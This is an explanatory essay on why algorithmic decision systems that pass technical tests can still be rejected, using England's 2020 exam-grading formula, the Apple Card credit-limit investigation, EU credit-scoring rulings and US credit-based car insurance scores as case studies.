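# Why AI systems that pass their technical tests can still be socially unacceptable, and what governance adds

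## What it means for an AI system to pass its tests and still be rejected

Banks, insurers, welfare offices and technology companies use AI systems, and older statistical formulas, to make or shape decisions about people. They normally test these systems before relying on them. Engineers measure how often the output is wrong, analysts compare results between groups such as men and women, and lawyers check the system against existing law. Here, a system is *technically compliant* when it meets every test that its makers and regulators set in advance. Some systems with good test results have still drawn public protest, been banned by regulators or been withdrawn by their makers. *Governance* means the laws, standards, audits, oversight bodies and appeal routes that decide what a system may do and who answers for it. Defenders of governance argue that it can deal with matters that testing leaves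 open.

England's 2020 school grades are an example. The government cancelled exams because of the coronavirus, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without them. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A formula then predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's past results in the subject and its current students' earlier attainment, and Ofqual adjusted the teachers' grades to fit that prediction. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the regulator chose the most accurate formula that did not systematically affect groups with particular protected characteristics. It tested the formula on 2019 data for 55 subjects at A level, the exams that decide most university places. In 51 of those subjects, the prediction was within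 one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. An equality analysis found no evidence of bias.

The A-level results came out on 13 August, with nearly 40% of marks lower than the teachers' grades, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’: Government pushed forward with flawed A-level algorithm despite other options*. Students protested, and the government dropped the formula on 17 August. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that the basic mistake was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public" (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020).

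### Four separate questions

Arguments about a case like this tend to run together four questions:

- Does the system do what its designers specified?
- Is it lawful?
- Do the people it affects accept it?
- Should they accept it?

The exam formula did what Ofqual specified. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, Taylor wrote that it had failed to win confidence while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Students also challenged whether it was lawful. ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* lists their grounds, including unlawful profiling under data protection law, irrationality and discrimination under the Equality Act. Their solicitors sent the first formal letter on 14 August, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). The government gave way on the 17th, before any court could rule,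 so the legal question was never settled. Students and parents plainly did not accept the grades. Whether they should have is a harder question, and the answer depends on which of their objections one considers.

### What a test can settle

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether a team built the system right, from *validation*, checking whether it built the right system. A bridge that matches its drawings passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawings put it across the wrong river. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that both methods compare components with a specification under anticipated conditions, and that neither generally captures how the software, staff and institutions will behave together in use. Drawing on the engineering field of systems safety, the paper treats scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness as properties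 of a component that are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

One example is an American model that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used past health costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Checking how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed this, because the problem was the choice of what to predict. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but still did not notice the problem.

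Ofqual's headline accuracy figure had a similar gap because it counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one grade either way. By that measure, a student who needed an A for a university place and received a B was graded accurately.

AI developers rely heavily on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures only what its designers built the tasks to test, which may differ from what the benchmark's title names. Psychologists call the match between the two *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth didn't define what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested.

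Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is a widely used test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. The rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This evidence is correlational, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias may be several things, in which case bias tests need not agree with each other. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies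 report with a new commercial model, but a good score is weak grounds for telling the public that the model is unbiased.

### Acceptance, acceptability and legitimacy

*Social acceptance* is the extent to which the people affected by a system actually tolerate or approve of it. In *Addressing “the ones behind”*, Scheer and Sonnberger use a scheme that combines attitude with behaviour. People who like a technology may merely approve of it or actively support it, and people who dislike it may refuse it inwardly or resist it openly. Quiet approval and quiet refusal look the same from the outside, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that people are content.

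Acceptance also depends on what people are responding to. When Ofqual consulted on its plans, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the formula. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that where regulators had tested acceptability, they had asked mostly about the process of calculating grades and much less about its effect on individuals. The four UK nations used differently designed formulas that year, and all four lost public confidence.

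People judge an AI system on much more than its accuracy. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, with each person rating 12 of them. Five perceived qualities predicted the average ratings very well: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Accuracy can affect how risky or beneficial a system seems, but an accurate system can still seem dishonest or appear to leave nobody accountable for its mistakes. Respondents rated short descriptions, however, and someone who has just lost a university place because of an AI system may weigh these qualities differently.

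*Acceptability* is whether a system deserves acceptance. People can tolerate a harmful system or reject a sound one. (Survey researchers, including Eriksson and colleagues, often use "acceptability" for what is here called social acceptance.) Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers need to examine both. His test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. A survey of today's residents can miss moral questions about risks to other countries and later generations, while an ethical analysis on its own usually leaves out the views of the people affected.

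*Legitimacy*, in the sociological sense used here, is people's belief that those who hold power over them through a system exercise it rightfully. A driver may think an insurance quote too high and still accept that the insurer is entitled to set it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, stresses that good performance does not guarantee this belief, since people also ask who made the rules, why, and how to challenge the result. For example, in an ordinary year, statistical evidence helps to set exam grade boundaries, and some students get lower grades than they hoped for. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that this process commands confidence because it is well established, and that in 2020 people may have thought a machine was taking over.

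Rejection does not prove a system wrong. Many people believed that the exam formula had penalised poorer students, and the Office for Statistics Regulation considers that belief a key cause of the anger. Yet the exam regulators' analyses showed that the gaps in attainment between groups had not widened. The chair of the House of Commons Education Committee put figures to Ofqual that seemed to show the opposite. At grades C and above, the difference between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.42% for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Both sets of figures can be right, because the chair's compared final grades with teachers' predictions, while the regulators' compared them with the results of earlier years. Ofqual's choice of earlier results as the baseline took the existing gaps as given.

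The unadjusted teachers' grades that replaced the formula's results had faults as well. Ofqual had calculated that they would raise the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools had also predicted more generously than others, so a student's grade would depend partly on how optimistic the school was. Taylor maintained that the formula, despite its defects, had reduced private schools' advantage compared with using the teachers' grades unadjusted.

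The complaint that individual students made seems much stronger. Ofqual knew that able students at historically weak schools could get lower grades than they deserved. It estimated that this affected about 0.2% of young people's grades, but it could not tell in advance which ones to change and relied on appeals to correct them. It also knew that its formula could not handle very small classes, and that giving more weight to teachers' grades in those classes favoured private schools. Taylor illustrated the wider problem with 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would get a B in the exam. A formula that gives out 200 Bs gets the total right, but it has to pick which students get them, and group averages do not answer the objection that none of those students had the chance to sit the exam. Schools Week's *Ex-Ofqual chair* records that Taylor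 later spoke of a "gross miscalculation" about acceptable ways to treat people.

### Terms from discrimination law

A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as sex or race, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. A *proxy* is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. For instance, a postcode is a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Deleting the race column from a lender's data therefore does not remove race from the model's predictions.

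Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank charges women more because they are women. *Disparate impact*, which American lending lawyers also call the *effects test*, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A minimum loan size could do this if one group mostly buys cheaper homes. Disputes about disparate impact often depend on whether the lender could have used a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another model that would serve the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

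A system's legal status can change even if the system doesn't. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a new federal rule that removed the effects test from the main US regulation on credit discrimination from 21 July 2026. The test survives in federal housing law and in some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A credit-card model with an unjustified racial gap could therefore breach the federal regulation on 20 July and comply with it on 21 July, with the same code and the same results for applicants.

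### One table, four measures of error

Disputes about error rates often arise because people divide the same mistakes by different totals. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications, 100 of which contain an error worth investigating, and a model flags 150 applications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application has an error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Application is correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
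| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

- *Accuracy* is the share of all applications that the model sorts correctly: (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people with correct applications whom the model flags: 90 / 900, or 10%.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong: 90 / 150, or 60%.
- The *false positive share* is the share of everyone in the group whom the model flags wrongly: 90 / 1,000, or 9%.

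The office can truthfully advertise 87% accuracy even though its investigators find nothing in three out of five flagged files. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a useless model that flagged nobody would score 90%.

The choice of measure matters even more in comparisons between groups. If 300 applications in a second group of 1,000 contain errors, and the model again flags 10% of the correct ones, it wrongly flags 70 people. The false positive share is then 7%, against 9% in the first group, although the false positive rates are identical. An auditor could report equal or unequal treatment from the same data. Amsterdam met this conflict when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model.

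All four measures also leave out how a flag affects the person flagged. Ninety wrongly flagged applicants may not mind a phone call, but they may go to court if their payments are suspended.

### Why older formulas count as evidence about AI

The exam formula and many of the scoring formulas that insurers and lenders have used for decades are still good evidence, even though they are not AI in the current sense. The objections to them are mostly about the decision and would apply whatever method produced it. A student who resents a grade based on the record of earlier pupils would have the same grievance if a neural network had calculated it. The Office for Statistics Regulation likewise applies its findings to every data-driven method that public bodies use to support decisions, including machine learning and AI.

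Scheer and Sonnberger go further and argue that people who reject a technology are mainly addressing the people who decided to develop, license or run it. Their argument is conceptual and draws mostly on energy projects, but it fits the exam case. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". Taylor replied, in a report that Schools Week quotes, that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines".

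The older cases are less useful for understanding objections that arise from the method itself. Ofqual could publish its formula, and a patient reader could follow it. Many machine-learning models are hard to explain that way, even to experts, and nobody can list in advance the right answers for a chatbot's open-ended conversations.

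## The Apple Card, whose credit limits were lawful but unexplained

Apple Card customers who disliked their credit limits had no published formula to read, as Ofqual's students did. One couple complained in 2019 that even Apple's staff could not explain the figures. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the card that August. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions, although advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". iPhone owners could apply in an app and start spending within minutes. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months, according to the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, wrote the report after the complaints.

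### The complaint and the bank's response

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer, began tweeting that Goldman Sachs had given him 20 times the Apple Card credit limit of his wife, Jamie. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where the law treats most of what a couple earns during marriage as belonging to both. He attributed the difference to sex discrimination by a "black box algorithm". Telford (2019), in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, reported that dozens of people then described similar experiences. One was Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had ten times his wife's limit although the couple had no separate assets or accounts. Goldman Sachs replied that it judged each applicant on individual income and creditworthiness and never on gender, so members of one family could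 receive very different decisions.

Jamie Heinemeier Hansson published her own account, *About the Apple Card* (2019), a few days later. She wrote that her credit score was higher than her husband's, that she had never made a late payment, and that the couple shared all their financial accounts. Apple Card representatives had told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". They gave her no explanation and no way to make her case. A manager who knew about the tweets then told her that her limit would rise to match her husband's, again without any real explanation.

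The increase did not satisfy her, because she objected to how the bank had treated her and how it might be treating women with less money and no audience. She wrote that the limit had never mattered to her livelihood and that getting it raised this way showed her that rich people nearly always get their way.

Goldman Sachs reviewed her file and that of Wozniak's wife, and raised both women's limits within days. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before seeking a higher limit. On 9 November the Department announced that it would investigate.

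### What the regulator found

The investigators read several thousand pages of records, met both companies and interviewed people who had complained. They also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the launch to the first complaints. They looked for both kinds of unlawful discrimination.

To check for disparate treatment, investigators looked for a policy of giving women lower limits, or for signs that the bank judged women and men by different standards, and found neither. To check for disparate impact, a specialist unit ran a regression analysis on the applicant data. It also found no violation, as women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had received similar outcomes.

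The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had sent in a discrimination complaint. The bank did so every time, citing factors such as credit score, income, existing debt and missed payments. All of these were lawful grounds for a decision, and the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's own policy.

### How a regression test for lending bias works

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, which lets an analyst study one factor while holding the others fixed. Dietrich (2003), an economist at the US agency that supervises national banks, describes the usual order of work in fair-lending analysis. Researchers first control for the relevant economic factors. They then check whether a prohibited factor, such as race, explains any systematic pattern that remains. A bare version for credit limits looks like this:

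limit = a + b × (strength of credit file) + c × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + remainder

The number *c* is the average difference between women's limits and those of men with equally strong credit files. If *c* is negative and further from zero than chance would plausibly produce, the analyst has evidence that women get less credit than equally qualified men. A real test replaces the single credit-file term with many separate terms for income, debts, payment history and so on.

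The analyst also has to know which applicants are women. American mortgage lenders report the sex and race of applicants, but analysts of other consumer loans often have to infer them. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, note that analysts use information such as names and addresses. Wrong guesses put some people in the wrong group, which tends to make a real difference between men and women look smaller. The Department did not publish how it identified the women in its data.

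A simple example shows how a bank can pass such a test while giving men much higher limits on average than women. Suppose the bank sets limits only by whether an applicant's credit file is thick, with several accounts and a long record, or thin. Applicants with thick files get $10,000 and those with thin files get $2,000. Among the bank's applicants, 70% of men and 40% of women have thick files.

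| | Share with a thick file ($10,000) | Share with a thin file ($2,000) | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | $7,600 |
| Women | 40% | 60% | $5,200 |

The men's average limit is 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $2,000 = $7,600, and the women's is 0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × $2,000 = $5,200. An analyst who compared only the averages would find that women get $2,400 less. Once the regression includes the type of file, *c* falls to zero, because a woman gets the same limit as a man with the same type of file. The whole gap comes from the 30-point difference in the share of men and women with thick files, multiplied by the $8,000 that a thick file adds to the limit.

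If the bank also took $1,000 off every woman's limit, the women's average would drop to $4,200 and the gap would grow to $3,400. In the regression, differences in the files would account for $2,400 of that gap, and *c* would be minus $1,000. The Department was looking for an unexplained gap like this and reported no sign of one.

American law does not treat an average gap as illegal in itself. Skanderson and Ritter explain that income, wealth and employment are related to creditworthiness and may also be related to sex, race or age, so lenders who use them can produce unequal averages without breaking the law. To count as illegal disparate impact, a practice must fall more heavily on *qualified* members of the protected group, and not merely on the group as a whole. (Regulation B, the federal rule that lost its disparate-impact test in July 2026, still contained it in 2019.)

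### What a clean regression leaves open

The result depends heavily on which factors the analyst controls for. Dietrich warns that gaps in the data make it difficult to include every relevant factor. If the bank weighed a factor the analyst cannot see, and men and women differ on it, *c* will reflect that difference and may suggest discrimination where there is none or hide it where there is some.

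Including a factor in the regression can also mislead. If a bank gave low limits to anyone who listed their occupation as "homemaker", the word that Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said tax forms forced her to use, nearly everyone affected would be a woman. But a regression that controlled for occupation would compare homemakers only with other homemakers, who were all treated alike, so *c* would be near zero. There is no evidence that Goldman Sachs had such a rule, but the example shows why an outsider would want to see the list of controls before relying on the result.

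The Department did not publish that list, the coefficients, or the average gap between men's and women's limits, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis or tell how large the raw difference was. It also did not describe any search for a less discriminatory alternative. A regression with good controls can establish that the bank treated applicants with equivalent credit files the same, but not whether it needed to reward extensive credit histories as much as it did, or whether another model would have predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

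Telford quoted Aaron Klein, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, as saying that women are better credit risks than men after controlling for income and other factors. If that held for Apple Card applicants, a woman would be a better risk than a man with an identical file, and giving them the same limit would give her slightly less credit than her risk warranted. The Department's published findings don't compare limits with later repayment, so they can't show whether this happened. The bank could not have corrected for such a difference directly, because the law bars lenders from considering an applicant's sex.

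Even so, the Department's finding deserves much more weight than the tweets. The stories that dozens of couples posted on Twitter cannot show how the bank treated women in general, because couples with equal limits had no reason to post. The Department had the records of nearly 400,000 applicants. Its examiners do this work routinely and had uncovered improper practices at other lenders the year before. There is good evidence that the bank did not give women lower limits than men with the same credit characteristics, at least in New York during the card's first three months.

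### Reasons for refusals but not for limits

The Department still criticised how the bank had dealt with its customers. Goldman Sachs could explain each complainant's limit when a regulator asked, so the model's decisions were explainable, but the complainants had not received those explanations. The Department thought the bank could have avoided the resulting confusion and the frustration of people who had to wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped the waiting period quickly, which showed that it could have reviewed limits sooner.

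The Department put part of the blame on haste. The bank was under pressure to launch by a particular date and seemed unprepared for its complex model to surprise people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the federal regulator of consumer finance, later recorded in its order against Goldman Sachs that the bank's contract with Apple set a target launch date of 1 March 2019 and gave Apple the right to seek $25 million as an incentive to launch early.

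Apple and Goldman Sachs were later penalized for breaking the law in a different part of the Apple Card business. Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined 89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024) reports that they launched the card despite third-party warnings that the system for handling disputed transactions was not ready. Some customers waited a long time for refunds, and some wrongly received lower credit scores. The CFPB also found that the companies had misled customers about interest-free payment plans. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, Goldman Sachs had to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million to customers, and Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. These violations did not involve bias, but they support the Department's view that the card launched before the people and procedures around it were ready.

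The Department identified no breach in the missing explanations. Federal law required lenders to give reasons when they denied credit, but not when they granted it on disappointing terms. The requirement applies to *adverse action*, which under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes refusing to lend substantially the amount an applicant requested, unless the lender offers a different amount and the applicant accepts or uses it. A customer who spends on the card has accepted the bank's offer, so the bank does not have to explain her limit, even if it is a twentieth of her husband's.

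Refusing a request for a higher limit can count as adverse action. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, refers to applications for an increase submitted in accordance with the lender's procedures. A bank that considers no such requests from new customers for six months arguably leaves them without that protection. Telford reported that Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had asked for an increase and not received one, but the Department did not discuss whether the bank owed her reasons for refusing.

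Giving reasons for a credit decision can reassure applicants, and it can also help them find mistakes in their credit files. The Department cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study that found errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing in 5% of consumers' credit reports. If a lender rejects an applicant because her file wrongly shows a missed payment, she will get a letter that may lead her to the error, but she gets no letter if the same error only cuts her credit limit to a fifth of what it should be.

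Apple and Goldman Sachs made two changes during the investigation. In June 2020 they started Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debt, that will lead to approval if completed. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The card's website also began to describe the kinds of data the bank used in its decisions. Both changes probably helped some applicants. But Path to Apple Card served rejected applicants, the only group the law already guaranteed an explanation, and neither change gave accepted customers the reasons for their own limits, which was what the original complaint had been about.

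### Shared finances and separate credit files

Much of the Department's evidence supports a reading less sympathetic to the complainants. Many of them believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms, which the Department called a common misconception. Lenders judge each person's own record of handling credit, and the couples' files showed that spouses typically had different scores and histories. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

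Apple Card's design made these differences more visible. Couples often share a credit card by making one spouse an *authorised user*, who can spend on the account without a credit check. Apple Card did not allow this, so a wife who might elsewhere have used her husband's card had to apply alone, and the couple could then compare their credit limits. Having been an authorised user on other cards may also have contributed to the gap, since lenders can give that status less weight than an account of one's own.

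The complainants were also people whom lenders usually approved. Almost all of them wrote to the Department because their earlier credit applications had led them to expect better. On this reading, affluent customers mistook an ordinary feature of credit scoring for sexism, and a lender with better customer service could have explained this in one phone call.

This explains a good deal, but it doesn't fully answer Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who said she had a higher credit score and a longer US credit history than her husband. Limits depend on more than scores, and a difference in personal income might account for the gap. The Department published no individual files, so outsiders can't tell why his limit was 20 times hers. The bank's decision to match the husbands' limits doesn't settle the question, because it might have done so to correct a mistake or to end bad publicity.

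The Department still had concerns about credit scoring, which it wrote "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality" even when a lender complies with the law. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, American lenders did not offer women credit independently and typically wanted a man to co-sign. Lenders may no longer ask about a future pregnancy or demand a husband's signature, but they may consider income, assets and credit history, all of which still reflect past discrimination. In the two-file bank, this would explain why fewer women had thick files to begin with. The regression takes that difference as given, much as Ofqual's baseline did with gaps in attainment.

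Credit files can also perpetuate inequality by leaving out information. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, do not typically report repayments, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports. A borrower who can get only this kind of loan may therefore damage her credit record by failing to repay but cannot improve it by repaying. The Department, drawing on research by the National Fair Housing Alliance, noted that people with limited access to mainstream lenders tend to belong to communities of colour. New models that lenders develop and test on past lending data can reproduce the same patterns.

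One possible remedy is to use other kinds of data, which Goldman Sachs tried after the launch. It invited some applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have rejected, to share their record of buying Apple devices. Those who passed could get a limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its predictions more accurate. This was only one experiment with a narrow kind of data, but it suggests that lenders cannot assume a fairer source of information exists.

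The misunderstanding about shared finances and the concern about past inequality are compatible. If a husband takes out the mortgage in his own name, he builds a credit record from it and his wife does not, and a lender who rewards that record applies the same rule to both. The Department advised couples to be aware of this effect and individuals to build credit in their own names. It also called for stronger, more modern laws on credit scoring and discrimination.

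### The European duty to explain a score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, addresses explanations for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

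Credit scoring exposed a weakness in this scheme, because one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that only its clients made decisions.

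Under that argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling made such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

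The Court of Justice of the European Union went on to define an adequate explanation in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

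Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude her right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved.

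In such a short explanation, the two-file bank could tell a customer that her limit is $2,000 because her file shows one card and no mortgage, and that it would have been $10,000 if she had several accounts in her own name. She could check those facts and object if they were wrong. But she could not learn from the explanation that women's limits averaged $2,400 less than men's, so a duty to explain individual decisions does not replace a regulator's statistical tests.

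It is also unclear whether the European duty would cover a case like the Apple Card. In both rulings, a company had refused the customer outright. Someone who complained about a low limit would first have to persuade a court that it affected her as significantly as a refusal would, which might be difficult for Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who described herself as a millionaire.

Enforcing the right can also take years. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give a customer the information she was due. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. She went back to court, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had no right to an explanation, but her Apple Card limit was raised within days of her husband's tweets to his many followers.

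## Credit scores in American car insurance

American car insurers use the same kind of credit files as the bank behind the Apple Card, but to predict how much a customer will cost in claims rather than whether she will repay a loan. Her record of repaying earlier debts is obviously relevant to whether she will repay a new one. Missed payments also help to predict claims, although nobody has established why. Regulators in most states accept that prediction as sufficient reason to charge her more, but only about a third of Americans call the practice fair.

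### From a credit file to a premium

A *credit-based insurance score* is a number calculated from a customer's credit file to predict her insurance claims. The analytics company Fair Isaac, now FICO, introduced one for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. According to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers use such scores where the law allows. The Miami Herald's *Where Your Credit Score Can and Can't Raise Your Insurance Costs* gives the weights in FICO's version: 40% for payment history, 30% for outstanding debt, 15% for the length of the credit history, 10% for recent applications for credit and 5% for the mix of credit types.

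The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, studied the practice for Congress. Its report, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), describes how developers build a score. They take past policies with known claims, look up each customer's credit information from the start of the period, and search for patterns that would have predicted the claims. Most models predict the *loss ratio*, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it receives.

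Suppose an insurer pays out 60 cents in claims for every dollar of premium overall, but 75 cents for customers with a recent missed payment. Their premiums already reflect factors such as age and driving record, so the missed payment seems to add information about their risk. To bring their claims down to 60 cents per dollar of premium, the insurer would multiply their premiums by 75/60, or 1.25.

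Some insurers use credit scores in *underwriting*, when they sort applicants into risk pools with different base prices. Others use them in *rating*, when they adjust the base price for the individual. Customers can rarely see the details, because insurers compete on how well they predict claims and keep their models secret. Some states require insurers to publish their models, and insurers told the FTC that most companies use different models in those states.

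### Accuracy as the main legal test

An *actuarially fair price* equals the expected cost of the customer's claims. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls this the traditional benchmark for insurance pricing. For example, the actuarially fair price for a driver with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss is $100. Insurers would charge more than this to cover expenses and profit.

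Insurers cannot observe a driver's true expected cost, so they estimate it from the average claims of people who resemble her. The actuarially fair price therefore depends on which facts the insurer considers. The same driver can have one fair price based on her age and car, and a higher one when her credit score is included.

State law generally forbids insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". The R Street Institute's *Why ‘big data’ will force insurance companies to think hard about race* explains that the first two standards protect customers from unreasonable profits and insurers from insolvency, and that the third is much vaguer. Regulators usually take it to mean that differences in price should reflect differences in expected claims. The Zebra's *Car insurance rating factors by state* notes that regulators generally require actuarial proof for every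 factor an insurer uses.

This reading has practical advantages. Every insurer treats customers differently, so the law needs some way to separate justified differences from arbitrary ones, and regulators can check claims data. It also helps keep insurers solvent, since an insurer that ignores risk may not collect enough to pay its claims. Legislators have made exceptions, most importantly for race, which insurers once used openly. Outside those exceptions, an insurer that wants to use credit history has to show that it predicts claims, but not why.

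### How well scores predict claims

Congress ordered the FTC's study in 2003, after critics complained that credit scores penalised people for medical and financial crises and raised prices for minority and low-income drivers. Five insurers, with 27% of the market in 2000, supplied data on about 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. They had first provided the data for a study that insurance trade associations commissioned. The FTC added earlier claims from an industry database, obtained race and ethnicity data from Social Security records, and weighted the sample to represent car owners nationwide.

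It then divided customers into ten equal groups by score and controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid 1.7 times as much in claims for the lowest-scoring tenth as for the highest-scoring tenth. The ratio was 2.2 for injuries to other people and about 2 for collision damage to the customer's own car. The difference arose mostly because low scorers filed more claims. Their claims were about the same size as everyone else's, except under the coverage that includes theft.

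These are differences between averages, and they are weak evidence about any one driver. The lowest-scoring tenth filed 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate of the highest-scoring tenth, but the vast majority of those low-scoring drivers filed none in a given year.

The FTC could not explain the link between credit scores and claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful on the road. Drivers in financial trouble may be distracted, may share a car and so put more miles on it, or may claim for small repairs that others would pay for out of pocket. The FTC could test only one idea, that people with low scores spend less on maintenance. If that were the main cause, scores should matter much less for newer cars. In property-damage claims, the ratio between the lowest and highest tenths of scores was 1.81 for the oldest cars and 1.68 for the newest,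 so maintenance can explain only a small part of the link.

The reason low credit scores predict claims matters for fairness, even where it makes no difference to the insurer's costs. A driver who files more claims because she cannot afford small repairs is not a more dangerous driver. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other groups attacked the FTC for endorsing scores without explaining the link, and said that on this reasoning insurers could price by hair colour. Hair colour would pass the accuracy test only if it predicted claims, but even then many drivers would object to paying more for having red hair. The comparison shows that the accuracy test can allow pricing many drivers would object to, though it does not discredit the FTC's data.

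### What poor credit costs today

LendingTree compared rates from June 2026 for a 30-year-old man with a clean driving record and a 2018 Honda CR-V. He would pay an average of $2,277 a year with good credit and $3,831 with poor credit, or 68% more. NerdWallet's *What to Know About a Credit-Based Insurance Score* puts the average difference at 67%, based on an analysis from August 2026.

Companies that sell insurance to real customers report smaller gaps. Jerry's *Does Credit Score Affect Car Insurance?* uses a year of quotes given to 1.7 million users of the company's app. Users with poor credit got quotes about 24% higher for full coverage, and 32% higher for the legal minimum, than users with excellent credit. Insurify's *Drivers With Bad Credit Pay 40% More for Car Insurance* reports a gap of 40%.

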